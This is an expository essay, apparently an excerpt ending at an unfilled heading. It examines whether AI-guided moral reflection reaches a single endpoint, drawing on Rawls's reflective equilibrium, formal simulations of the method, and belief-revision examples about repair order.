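# Path dependence and multiple endpoints in AI-guided moral reflection

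## How an AI guides moral reflection, and what a single endpoint would mean

Moral reflection means examining one's own moral views and changing them where they are inconsistent. People do this alone, with friends, in philosophy seminars, and now with AI systems. An AI system acts as a guide when it asks a person about cases, points out where two answers conflict, and proposes general principles that would account for the answers. The person revises their views, the guide asks again, and after enough rounds the views may stop changing. The views the person holds at that point are the endpoint.

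It is an open question whether a person would reach the same endpoint however the guide proceeded. Every guide has to choose a first question and how to word it. If a different first question would have led the same person to different settled views, then those views depend partly on the guide as well as on the person. The problem predates chatbots, since it also arises for the philosophical method that AI-guided reflection imitates.

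### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, when he asked what justifies a rule of inference in logic. He answered that people keep a rule if it yields the inferences they accept, and keep an inference if it follows the rules they are unwilling to give up. When a rule and an inference conflict, they have to give up one of them. Rawls (1999) applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, and named it reflective equilibrium.

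The process starts from a person's commitments, meaning any moral claims the person currently accepts, such as "what he did to her was wrong" or "everyone should keep promises". Rawls started only from "considered judgments", which a person makes confidently, calmly and with nothing to gain from the answer. He thought people were sure that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure about the correct distribution of wealth and authority. Even the firm convictions are provisional fixed points, which later reflection may overturn.

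Principles come next. These are general moral claims that should account for many judgments about cases. A principle can look just like a general commitment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes principles from judgments. A judgment expresses what the person already thinks, while a principle is a proposed description of what they think, which they may reject. When a principle and a judgment disagree, Rawls wrote, "we have a choice" between revising the judgment and revising the assumptions that produced the principle. A person who goes back and forth in this way until the principles and judgments fit has reached reflective equilibrium.

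Writers use "reflective equilibrium" for both a process and a state. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, distinguishes a state of someone's beliefs, a method for doing philosophy, and a theory of what justifies beliefs. It is safest to keep the term for the state, since a person can follow the method for years without reaching equilibrium. A person can also reach equilibrium and then lose it, because, as Rawls noted, a new case may upset it. A definition of the state describes a good endpoint but doesn't settle how many there are. According to the handout, the method assumes neither that anyone will reach an equilibrium nor that there is only one.

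A person reaches narrow reflective equilibrium by considering only principles that already roughly match their judgments and resolving the discrepancies. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires weighing rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them, which may drastically change the person's views.

Rawls held that the aim of moral philosophy is wide reflective equilibrium, but doubted that anyone could fully reach it, since nobody can examine every possible view. An AI guide could present far more views to a person than a seminar could. It still could not present all of them, or even present them all at once, so something has to determine which ones it presents and when.

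### One session, step by step

Suppose Ana uses an AI guide to work out what she owes to strangers in need. At every step, someone has to make a choice.

1. The guide elicits judgments. It describes a child drowning in a shallow pond, a case that Peter Singer made famous in 1972, and asks whether Ana must wade in although the water will ruin her £3,000 watch. She says yes. It then asks whether she may spend £3,000 on a holiday when the same sum, given to a health charity, would save a child abroad. She says yes again, with less confidence. The guide has chosen the cases, their order and their wording. Ana has to choose whether the hesitant answer should count.

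2. The guide restates her view and asks whether it has the view right. It chooses the words of the summary, and Ana chooses whether to accept them.

3. The guide proposes a principle: anyone who can prevent a death for £3,000 must do so. Other principles fit the pond equally well, for instance that people must rescue those in front of them, or must help when nobody else can. The guide chooses which of these Ana hears first, and she chooses whether to take it seriously.

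4. The guide points out a conflict. The proposed principle makes the holiday wrong, and Ana has just said that it is permissible. Most people's views contain several tensions of this kind, so the guide also chooses which one to raise.

5. The guide offers repairs, that is, changes to Ana's commitments that would remove the inconsistency. She could give up her judgment about the holiday or her judgment about the pond. She could also reject the principle as it stands and limit it to people nearby, or to emergencies in which she alone can help. The guide chooses which repairs to list. Ana chooses among them, or thinks of her own.

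6. The guide tests the repair and the cycle repeats. If Ana has limited the principle to people nearby, it might ask about a child in another country whom she could save by remotely switching off a pump, at the same cost to her. Eventually no new case moves her, or else she or the guide decides that they have done enough.

The method gives little guidance on the choice in the fifth step. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* lists three policies: revise one of the conflicting items arbitrarily, revise whichever seems less plausible, or revise whichever really is less plausible. A reference entry also titled *Reflective Equilibrium* adopts the second, so the person decides each case by what seems most likely to be correct. That is sensible, but how plausible a claim seems to Ana may depend on what she has just been thinking about. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in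 Decision-Support Systems* (2023), a proposal to combine the method with AI, concedes that wide reflective equilibrium supplies no quasi-algorithmic procedure for moral decisions. Anyone who builds a guide therefore has to add such a procedure or leave the choice to the model.

The handout also raises the question of whether a person must revise whenever two of their commitments conflict, or only when they believe the two conflict. If belief were required, equilibrium would be too easy, since a lazy or illogical person could reach it without effort. So a conflict must count even if the person doesn't believe it exists. But in practice people revise only in response to conflicts they notice, and in a guided session those are mostly the ones the guide brings up.

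Real sessions are looser than Ana's. The instructions for one chatbot, printed in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), set out a loop. The chatbot summarises an event in one neutral sentence and asks the user to restate it. It then offers small topics for discussion, sums up where it and the user agree and differ, and ends the round with an open question. The loop repeats until the user ends it or the platform times out. Neither event shows that the user's views have settled, so the point where the conversation stops may not be an endpoint.

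### Kinds of guide

Some proposed guides, known in the philosophical literature as artificial moral advisors, reason from values that the user has already stated. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case for them, which is that people often fall short of their own standards because of bias, limited attention or the complexity of a decision, and that an AI could help them apply those standards. Such an advisor should in theory add nothing of its own. The paper also describes an objection from Leuenberger (2025) that a personalised advisor will extrapolate conservatively from what the user already believes and so leave less room for moral development. Leuenberger would prefer a generalist advisor that shows people competing views. In Rawls's terms, the generalist leads people towards a wide equilibrium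 instead of the narrow one they would approach with a personalised advisor.

Socratic questioners hold back conclusions and try to develop the user's own reasoning. Landes and colleagues, in another 2025 paper that the Oxford group cites, call them "inspiration machines" and contrast them with systems that act as moral authorities. Even a system that only asks questions can influence the endpoint, because it chooses the questions. Some designs also have a direction built in. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), which compares role personas for moral assistants based on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), says that such assistants should reveal users' blind spots and promote "higher moral reasoning". It judges the Socratic persona strong but lopsided. It recommends making a "Virtue Exemplar" persona the default, switching to Socratic questioning when a user asks to explore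 their values, and then switching back, so the user would have two different guides during one reflection.

Rivelli (2025) describes *AIMED*, a workflow for expert groups that divides the labour more cautiously. Human experts supply the normative premise, the AI drafts several competing proposals, and a separate committee of humans picks one or rejects them all, recording its reasons. People make the final choice, but the AI still has a large part in determining their options.

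Other tools argue against the user's view. CONSIDER, a prototype that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built at the University of Oxford, does this for "radical moral disagreements", their term for polarised, identity-laden disputes such as those over abortion or immigration. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a particular war was justified. One AI agent draws out the user's core belief, the reasons behind it and how strongly the user holds it, then writes a summary for the user to confirm or amend. A second agent uses the summary to construct a profile of an opponent, with its own core values, non-negotiable commitments and main reason for rejecting the user's stance. A third argues from the profile and tries to identify whether the dispute is over facts or values. Other models then analyse the transcript and show the user where the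 two sides agreed and disagreed, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty. The second agent writes the profile before the argument starts because an opponent improvised in conversation might drift towards the user's wording or simply invert it.

CONSIDER aims at "value clarification" rather than agreement, and its designers give three reasons. First, radical disagreements are partly defined by the fact that different coherent moral frameworks can support opposing positions on the same issue, so there is often no principled middle ground. Second, a change in someone's rating is ambiguous. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, or may have been tired or deferential. Third, they borrow from John Stuart Mill the idea that an opposing view is worth hearing because it may be true, because it may be partly true, or because answering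 it deepens one's grasp of one's own position, and none of these benefits requires agreement.

These are good reasons against pushing opponents together, but they leave open whether one user would come out of CONSIDER with the same view on two different occasions. Clarification seems to require something like that, because clarifying a view means bringing out what was already there. If a libertarian opponent and a religious opponent each left the same user with a different "clarified" position on immigration, it would be hard to say which session had clarified the user's values and which had altered them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues raise the related concerns that language models may generate too narrow a range of opponents and that regular users may adopt the system's vocabulary as their own. Sixteen experts tried the prototype at a seminar in February 2026, but no controlled study has yet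 measured its effects on users' views.

### Four ways in which endpoints can multiply

Rawls asked whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether it is unique and whether anyone can reach it. He suggested that the equilibrium a person reaches might depend on their initial judgments, the course of their reflection, or both, but he set these questions aside as too difficult to answer. They are easier to study now that researchers have built formal models of reflection and run experiments on moral judgment. Interpreting these models and experiments requires distinguishing four things.

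| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-point dependence | Different initial commitments lead to different endpoints. | Ana thinks distance matters morally and Ben does not; the same questions leave them with different principles of aid. |
| Path dependence | The same initial commitments lead to different endpoints because the steps, their order or their wording differ. | Ana settles on a demanding principle if the pond comes first, and on a lenient one if the holiday does. |
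| Non-uniqueness | More than one endpoint satisfies the standard for a good endpoint, whatever route led there. | The demanding and the lenient principle would each fit a coherent set of judgments that Ana could accept on reflection. |
| Random variation | The same initial commitments and the same procedure lead to different endpoints by chance. | Ana repeats an identical session with no memory of the first, wavers on one hard case, and settles elsewhere. |

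Non-uniqueness (more than one good endpoint exists) and path dependence (the endpoint a person reaches depends on the route) can each occur without the other. Ana might have two good endpoints open to her even though every permitted route leads to the same one. Or two routes might lead her to different endpoints because one stopped early, at a set of views with an unnoticed contradiction, in which case there may still be only one good endpoint. Path dependence is evidence of non-uniqueness only when both endpoints meet the standard.

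Random variation is easy to mistake for path dependence when the guide is a language model. Such models generate text by sampling from probabilities, and Rivelli cites studies in which identical prompts produced different outputs. Two sessions with the same script can therefore diverge. If sampling happens to produce the demanding principle on Monday and the lenient one on Tuesday, chance has selected the route, and whether that matters depends on how sensitive Ana's endpoint is to the route. If one pond-first session and one holiday-first session end differently, that shows very little unless we also know how much pond-first sessions differ among themselves.

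### Convergence within one person and between people

Intrapersonal convergence holds if one person with one set of initial commitments would reach the same endpoint by every permitted route. Interpersonal convergence holds if people with different initial commitments reach the same endpoint. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) traces the distinction to Kelly and McGrath. It explains that intrapersonal convergence is in doubt because the rules of the process leave some choices open, and the same person could make them differently.

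Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between people, and they have a fairly good reply to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon advises someone whose equilibrium conflicts with another person's to look for where their reflections diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If neither decision looks worse, then perhaps both views are equally justified. This pluralist result need not trouble anyone who only wanted to know what they themselves think, since Ana and Ben can differ because they value different things.

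That explanation can't be used within one person, and its absence matters most when someone presents the endpoint as that person's idealized values. These are what the person would value after reflecting under specified ideal conditions, such as full information and no errors of reasoning, and they may differ from what the person values now.

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to give away part of her income according to the values she would hold on reflection. After a pond-first session, the assistant gives away a third of her income. After a holiday-first session, it would have given almost nothing. Ana began with the same commitments either way, so her initial values don't explain the difference.

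## How the endpoint depends on the starting judgments

Ana and Ben settled on different principles of aid because they began with different judgments about distance. Philosophers disagree about how much of such a difference survives reflection. Critics of reflective equilibrium, beginning with Peter Singer in 1974, have argued that much of it does, while defenders have expected reflection to bring people closer together. For decades both sides relied on what seemed plausible, because nobody had described the method precisely enough to count its endpoints. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run.

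### The parts of the model

The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates it with four sentences about trolley cases, which are thought experiments about saving several people at the cost of one life:

- Judge: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
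- Bystander: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman and not five.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workmen.
- Principle: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Arguments connect the sentences. In this example, the principle implies the judge sentence, the bridge sentence and the negation of the bystander sentence. Anyone who accepts the bystander sentence must therefore reject the principle to be consistent.

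In the model, a person's commitments are sentences from the pool, and the person may have no view on some sentences. Commitments can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can include sentences that an argument would show to be contradictory. Someone could accept both the principle and the bystander sentence without noticing that they conflict. The person also has a theory, a set of principles from the same pool. A theory has to be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it. The commitments and the theory together make up the person's state.

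Suppose someone starts by accepting the judge, bystander and bridge sentences, as many people do. These three are consistent with each other, but the only general principle in the pool implies two of them and contradicts the third.

### How the model scores a state

The model scores each state on three measures, and each has a maximum of 1.

Account measures how closely the commitments match the content of the theory. The model goes through the pool one sentence at a time and adds up penalties. It adds 1 if the commitments and the theory contradict each other about the sentence, 1 if the person has a commitment on which the theory is silent, and 0.3 if the theory implies something on which the person has no view. If n is the number of sentences, not counting negations, then

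account = 1 − (total penalty ÷ n)²

Faithfulness measures how closely the current commitments match the initial ones. It uses the same formula, with a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment the person has dropped or reversed and no penalty for new commitments. Beisbart and colleagues mention two reasons for including it. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and a person who moves too far from them may have changed the subject.

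Systematicity rewards a theory that derives a lot from a few principles:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences in the content)²

A theory with a single principle therefore scores 1, and an empty theory scores 0 by stipulation.

The overall score, which the 2021 paper calls the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

Z = w₁ × account + w₂ × systematicity + w₃ × faithfulness

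The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. They are needed because the measures conflict. A person can usually account for more commitments by adding principles, but this makes the theory less systematic.

A state is a global optimum if no other state has a higher score, given the same initial commitments. A global optimum is a full equilibrium if its commitments exactly match the content of its theory.

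### How the process runs and why it stops

The process alternates between two steps. In the theory step, the person keeps their commitments and adopts whichever theory gives the highest score. In the commitment step, they keep the theory and adopt whichever commitments give the highest score. When several options tie for the highest score, the person keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. The process stops when neither step changes anything.

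Freivogel runs the trolley example with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Two options in the theory step are the principle alone and a theory that lists the three initial judgments. The principle contradicts the bystander commitment, which carries a penalty of 1. It is also part of its own content, and the person has no view on it yet, which adds 0.3. Its account score is therefore 1 − (1.3 ÷ 4)², or 0.894. The list has a higher account score, 0.994, but it uses three principles to derive four sentences, so its systematicity is only 0.75. Overall, the principle scores 0.942 and the list 0.909.

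Once the principle is the theory, the person uses the commitment step to bring their commitments into line with it. They reverse the bystander judgment and accept the principle, which raises the score to 0.994. Freivogel reports that the process ends there, in a full equilibrium.

The process always stops. Each change to the theory or commitments raises the score, because the person keeps the current ones when there is a tie. The person therefore can't return to an earlier state, which would have a lower score. A finite pool allows only finitely many states, so the changes must end.

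The person may stop at a state that isn't the best one available. In his doctoral dissertation, *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) compares the states to squares on a chessboard. Suppose each row is a theory and each column a set of commitments. At each step the person compares only the squares in a single row or column, so they can stop on a square that is the best in both its row and its column even though a better one lies in a different row and column. To reach the better square, they would have to change theory and commitments together.

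In small examples, the process seems to rarely stop short of a global optimum. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting sets in a seven-sentence example, and 95% of the stopping points were global optima. Of those, 75% were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

### Two ways to resolve the trolley conflict

The person in the trolley example could also keep the bystander judgment and reject the principle. Their theory would then be the list of three judgments, with no general principle. The formulas above can be used to compare the two endpoints, first with Freivogel's weights and then with most of systematicity's weight moved to faithfulness.

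| | Give up the bystander judgment | Give up the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The principle | The three initial judgments |
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.9938 | 0.9125 |
| Score with weights 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.9750 | 0.9875 |

Giving up the bystander judgment scores higher with the first weights, and giving up the principle scores higher with the second, though some third state might beat both with the second weights. Both states have perfect account, so only the weights for systematicity (w₂) and faithfulness (w₃) matter. Keeping the principle gains 0.25 × w₂ and loses 0.0625 × w₃, so giving it up scores higher only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity.

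That factor of four depends on the squares in the formulas, which penalize small departures only lightly. Reversing one judgment out of four lowers the faithfulness score by a sixteenth. Without the squares, the factor would be two. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a technical report on the model, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) point out that the 2021 paper gives no reason for squaring the term.

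The same starting judgments can therefore support different endpoints, depending on how much weight simplicity gets relative to staying close to those judgments. Beisbart and colleagues leave open how these weights should be set. They might be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be chosen by each person. In a guided session, the weights may be set without anyone deliberately choosing them. For example, a guide that keeps pressing for one simple principle to cover every case is giving systematicity a large weight.

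The endpoint also depends on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose the pool also contained the principle that people may redirect an existing threat but may not create a new one, and suppose this implied all three initial judgments. A person who adopted it could keep everything they started with and score 1 on every measure, whatever the weights. The conflict existed only because the pool had one principle in it. The model fixes the pool at the outset, so it doesn't cover a guide suggesting a case or principle that the person hadn't thought of, which may be a guide's largest contribution.

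### Small changes to the starting judgments

In the seven-sentence example from the 2021 paper, only the starting judgments vary. The example has two rival principles, P and Q, and five further judgments. P implies judgments 1, 2 and 3 and the negation of 4. Q implies judgments 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 2. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

| Starting commitments | Final theory | Initial commitments lost |
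|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | P | None |
| 1, 2, 3 and Q | P | Q |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 and the negation of 4 | P | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | P or Q, by chance | 4 and 5, or 1 and 2 |

The first three starts lead to the same endpoint, although one of them contains a contradiction and another contains a judgment that P can't explain. The last start differs from the one above it in only one judgment, since it includes 4 and not its negation. P and Q now cover three judgments each, and nothing favours either, so the endpoint is a matter of luck.

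In this last case, the process first adopts a theory with two principles, choosing at random between two tied options, Q with judgment 1 and P with judgment 5. Suppose it picks Q and 1. The person reverses judgment 2, which Q contradicts. The next theory step removes judgment 1 as a separate principle because the theory is simpler without it, and the person then drops it as a commitment too. They end with Q and have lost 1 and 2. If the process had picked P and 5, they would have ended with P and lost 4 and 5. Both endpoints are full equilibria, so the outcome is not unique, and chance determines which good endpoint the person reaches.

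### How often different starts lead to the same endpoint

Freivogel used the model to measure convergence on a larger scale. He generated 13,000 structures, each with seven sentences and between five and eight random arguments, and drew two random starting sets for each, which gave 26,000 setups. He used the weights from the trolley example, which he had found by searching for weights at which the process often reaches full equilibria. He counted only full equilibria as endpoints, on the grounds that critics can't hold a bad result against the method if the process stopped too early. When options tied, the program followed every branch.

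Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. About 77% of those (10,440) reached exactly one, so the starting commitments determined the full equilibrium. In the other 23%, the same starting commitments led to two or more full equilibria, so intrapersonal convergence failed. These percentages exclude the nearly half of all setups that never reached a full equilibrium, and any branch that stopped at a worse state, so they may overstate how often a person's starting commitments would lead to a single endpoint.

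Convergence between different starts was much rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each starting set led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (about 27%) the two equilibria were the same. Freivogel considers this respectable for starting sets drawn at random. Real people who discuss a topic usually agree about much of it already, which should make convergence more likely, but they also have far more than seven sentences to disagree about.

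Two endpoints can differ without conflicting, so Freivogel also checked whether they were compatible, meaning that someone could accept all the commitments of both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both starts reached a full equilibrium, the starting sets were compatible in 7% of pairs and the endpoints in 31%. Some of this increase comes from removing contradictions within each set, which has little to do with agreement between people. A starting set that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with everything, whereas a full equilibrium is always consistent. Reflection also made some compatible pairs incompatible. Of the compatible starting pairs, 17% led to incompatible endpoints, because no attractive theory covered both sets and each start led to a different simple theory.

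Compatibility is all or nothing, so Freivogel added a measure of degree. For each sentence, the measure counts 2 if one endpoint accepts it and the other rejects it, 1 if only one of them takes a view, and 0 otherwise. Similarity is then

similarity = 1 − (total ÷ 2n)

The two trolley endpoints above agree about the judge and the bridge but contradict each other about the bystander and the principle. They score 4 out of a possible 8, so their similarity is 0.5. In the simulations, the median similarity of endpoints was slightly higher than that of the starting sets, and the gain was a little larger for pairs that began far apart. Similar starting sets also tended to lead to similar endpoints. Freivogel thinks the demand for systematicity explains the gains, since few theories derive many claims from few principles, which leaves fewer ways to disagree. When he gave systematicity more weight,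 more of the endpoints were compatible.

### Whether any view can be an endpoint

Some critics say that reflective equilibrium could justify almost anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 random structures and ran the process from every possible starting set (2,186 for seven sentences). In the median structure, 870 of the starting sets reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria, so many starting sets led to the same endpoint.

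The 22 endpoints still covered a wide range. In all 30 structures, every sentence appeared in the commitments of some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. If these were moral claims, there would be none that reflection always led people to accept or always led them to reject. Most of this variety came from using different starting sets. The endpoints reached from a single starting set covered every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

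Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is pluralist but does not permit every outcome. That seems right for one person with fixed starting commitments, because the process greatly narrows the positions they can reach. It is less reassuring for a whole population, because on any given question some starting commitments can lead to one answer and others to the opposite answer. He replies that people who learn of such disagreements may have reason to reflect further, and the model has no way to represent this.

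Results from a different model are less encouraging for groups. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and they placed many constraints on how members deliberated. They still found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

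### What the simulations leave out

Freivogel's simulations use only seven sentences, whereas he mentions a detailed application of the method to a precautionary principle that involves more than a hundred elements. He expects more sentences to produce more ties and so more endpoints. The arguments in his simulations are also random, while real moral claims come in groups that share concepts and reasons. It is hard to say in which direction this difference would change the results. The simulated people never talk to each other, so they can't change their minds after hearing a good objection.

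The original model's most important limit for guided reflection is that ties are its only source of path dependence. Each step compares every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, at once. Inconsistencies aren't repaired one by one, so the order of repair can't matter. A real person working with a guide considers a few things at a time. The 77% figure is how often the starting point determines the full equilibrium for a reasoner who overlooks nothing, so we shouldn't expect the same rate from Ana.

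Freivogel and Cacean tested versions of the model that come closer to ordinary reflection. The technical report's *Introduction* describes two local versions, in which a person can change their attitude to only one sentence in each step. The other two versions search as widely as the original. One local and one wide-searching version keep the squared formulas, and the other two drop the squares. Freivogel and Cacean ran all four on pools of six to nine sentences with 36 combinations of weights, 576,000 setups in total.

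Local search can leave a person stuck at a state that no single change improves, even though a combination of changes would. According to the report's *Summary*, the stopping points of local search were global optima less often than those of the wider search, and the share fell as the pool grew. One likely reason is that some arguments have two premises, so a sensible revision may require two changes together. Ties also seemed more common in local search. But many of the resulting branches rejoined and ended at the same point, especially in the local version without squares, according to the chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, so branching doesn't by itself mean that the endpoints differ.

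The same chapter reports that 58% of setups had more than one global optimum. Random choices and narrow search can't explain this figure, because global optima don't depend on the search method. The 58% isn't directly comparable with the 23% in Freivogel's study, which used a single set of weights and counted only full equilibria that the process reached.

Freivogel and Cacean found no version that was best overall, and they warn that their results are not a solid basis for extrapolating to larger pools of sentences. A published reconstruction of the trolley debate has 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion sets of commitments. That is too many to compare in a single step, so any realistic process has to search locally, and the simulations are least informative about pools this large.

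### Whether equilibrium preserves prejudice

If endpoints depend on starting judgments, they may also inherit the flaws in those judgments. People's initial moral views come partly from upbringing, self-interest and prejudice. A process that rewards both fit and closeness to the start may only make these views more coherent without correcting them. Catherine Elgin, a leading advocate of the method, worries that what people accept is "fraught with idiosyncrasy and vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Rawls's restriction to considered judgments doesn't remove a prejudice that someone holds calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain from it.

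Beisbart and colleagues answer that the method's conservatism depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Freivogel examined the charge of conservatism in detail in his dissertation and in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (2024). The dissertation splits the charge into three questions: whether equilibrium leads to substantial change, whether it removes "garbage" from the starting views, and whether it makes views more systematic. In simulations, the model did significantly better than deliberately conservative procedures for some weights, but for others it was worse than a simple baseline at removing inconsistencies. It generally did well when account and systematicity had most of the weight, and Freivogel suspects that critics have overlooked the role of such theoretical virtues.

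This is a good reply to the claim that reflection leaves people roughly where they were, but it has a drawback. The technical report found that when faithfulness has less weight, the best states lie further from the initial commitments and also further from one another. A method less tied to a person's starting views is therefore also likely to offer them more scattered endpoints.

The reply also shows only that views change, not that they improve. Someone might believe that the members of some group matter less than other people, and accept everything that follows from this and nothing else. Their theory has one principle, their commitments match it exactly, and they haven't moved from their starting point. They therefore score 1 on all three measures, and no choice of weights will change their commitments. Reflection of this kind can remove a judgment that conflicts with most of what a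 person believes, as it did with the bystander judgment. It can correct a prejudice this way, but it can also remove a bigot's one humane belief.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium would say that this person hasn't reflected enough, since they haven't weighed rival principles or the evidence against their view. The 2021 model can represent some of this wider reflection by building background theories into the arguments. If a principle conflicted with the evidence, the person's commitments would then be inconsistent, and they would have to revise at least one of them. But the evidence has to be in the model's arguments from the start, and in a real session someone has to bring it up.

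## Which inconsistency is repaired first, and how

A real person, unlike the simulated reasoner of the previous section, repairs conflicts one at a time. A guide points out one conflict, the person repairs it, and the guide looks for another. Each repair changes which conflicts remain, so the order may matter even for someone who makes no mistakes and never chooses at random.

### What logic leaves open

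Ana's session about strangers in need contained three claims that can't all be true:

1. She must ruin her watch to save the child in the pond.
2. She may spend the same sum on a holiday and not save a child abroad.
3. If she must pay in one of these cases, she must pay in the other.

Any two of these claims are consistent, so dropping any one removes the inconsistency. Logicians call such a set minimally inconsistent. Ana therefore has three minimal repairs, one for each claim she could drop. Each repair leaves a pair of claims called a maximal consistent subset, because adding back the third would restore the contradiction. She can tell by logic alone that at least one claim is false, but not which one.

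Belief revision theory studies how to change a body of beliefs. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) gave the field its standard model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model uses a selection function to pick the best of the maximal subsets. If it picks several, the person keeps only the claims that appear in all of them. If Ana treated her three pairs as equally good and picked all of them, she would keep nothing, since no claim appears in all three.

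Once specified, the selection function settles everything that logic leaves open, so the result is unique. But the function can follow many different rankings of beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed that people should be most willing to give up beliefs with little explanatory power, so a law of nature would normally outrank a single fact. In ethics, the same ranking would favour principles over judgments about cases, and moral philosophers disagree about whether principles should have that priority. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* (2015), observes that giving plausible principles priority over judgments about cases would make standard forms of consequentialism much easier to defend.

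The right repair can also depend on whether someone holds a view separately or links it to another view. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob also believes that the party will support the subsidy, and he believes that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. So far, they agree about everything. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A guide that summarises a person's views could likewise list two separate judgments, or one judgment and a link to the other. Both summaries might be accurate, but a later repair could go in opposite directions depending on which one the person accepted.

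### Two conflicts in two orders

Suppose Ana also holds three views about promises, with different degrees of confidence:

- a: I may miss a promised dinner to drive a stranger to hospital (0.6).
- b: Breaking a promise is always wrong (0.7).
- c: I may break a promise to tell a violent man where his victim is (0.8).

The principle b conflicts with both cases, but the cases don't conflict with each other, so the maximal consistent subsets are {b} and {a, c}. The numbers represent how right each claim seems to Ana before she notices the conflicts. They can't be probabilities, because the probabilities of two incompatible claims can't add up to more than 1.

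Whenever the guide raises a conflict, Ana drops the claim she is less confident in. If the guide first raises the conflict between a and b, she drops a. The guide then raises the conflict between b and c, and she drops b, so she ends with {c}. If the guide first raises the conflict between b and c, she drops b, no conflict remains, and she ends with {a, c}. The conflict the guide raises first therefore determines whether she thinks she may drive the stranger to hospital.

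Ana reached the endpoint {c} by giving up a because it conflicted with b, and then giving up b as well. Nothing she still believes conflicts with a, so removing b alone would have been enough, and {c} is not a maximal consistent subset. She can fix this by reconsidering the dropped claims at the end and taking back any that fit with what remains. She then takes back a, and both routes lead to {a, c}.

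This kind of reconsideration works here, but it doesn't always. Suppose the dinner is with Ana's family, and she also holds d, that her family's plans come before a stranger's needs (0.5). This conflicts only with a. If the guide raises the conflict between a and b first, Ana drops a, and then drops b because of c. She ends with {c, d}, and she can't take back a because it conflicts with d. If the guide raises the conflict between b and c first, she drops b, then drops d because it conflicts with a, and ends with {a, c}. On the first route, she keeps d only because she had already dropped a, which is stronger than d, in favor of b, which she later gave up.

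A stronger form of reconsideration also solves this problem. Ana may take back a dropped claim if she is more confident in it than in every claim it conflicts with, and she then drops those weaker claims. If she holds {c, d}, for example, she takes back a and drops d. This rule gives the same endpoint for every order as long as her confidence in each claim stays fixed, no two claims tie and all conflicts are between pairs. The claim she is most confident in always stays, and everything that conflicts with it goes. The same then applies to the claim she is most confident in among those that remain, and so on.

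But a person's confidence in a view may rise after they defend it against an objection. Suppose each of Ana's three original claims gains 0.15 in confidence whenever it survives a conflict. If the guide raises the conflict between a and b first, Ana drops a, and her confidence in b rises to 0.85. This is higher than her 0.8 for c, so she then drops c and ends with {b}. If the guide raises the conflict between b and c first, she drops b as before and ends with {a, c}.

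| How Ana repairs conflicts | Endpoint if a comes first | Endpoint if c comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the less confident claim | {c} | {a, c} |
| Also takes back dropped claims that fit | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| Also gains 0.15 for each claim that survives a conflict | {b} | {a, c} |

Reconsideration no longer helps. On the first route, neither a nor c is consistent with b. The stronger form of reconsideration also fails, because b has survived two conflicts and stands at 1.00, well above both claims it displaced. Each endpoint is a maximal consistent subset, and Ana has no reason by her own standards to leave either. Any gain above 0.10 has the same effect, since b only needs to exceed c.

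Ana's extra confidence in b looks like a mistake. She kept b over a only because she was already more confident in it, so keeping b gives her no new evidence, and raising her confidence counts the same support twice. But if she had thought of a good new reason for b while defending it against a, the same rise from 0.70 to 0.85 would be reasonable. The order of the conflicts would still have determined when she thought of the reason and what she dropped because of it.

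### A condition for a single endpoint

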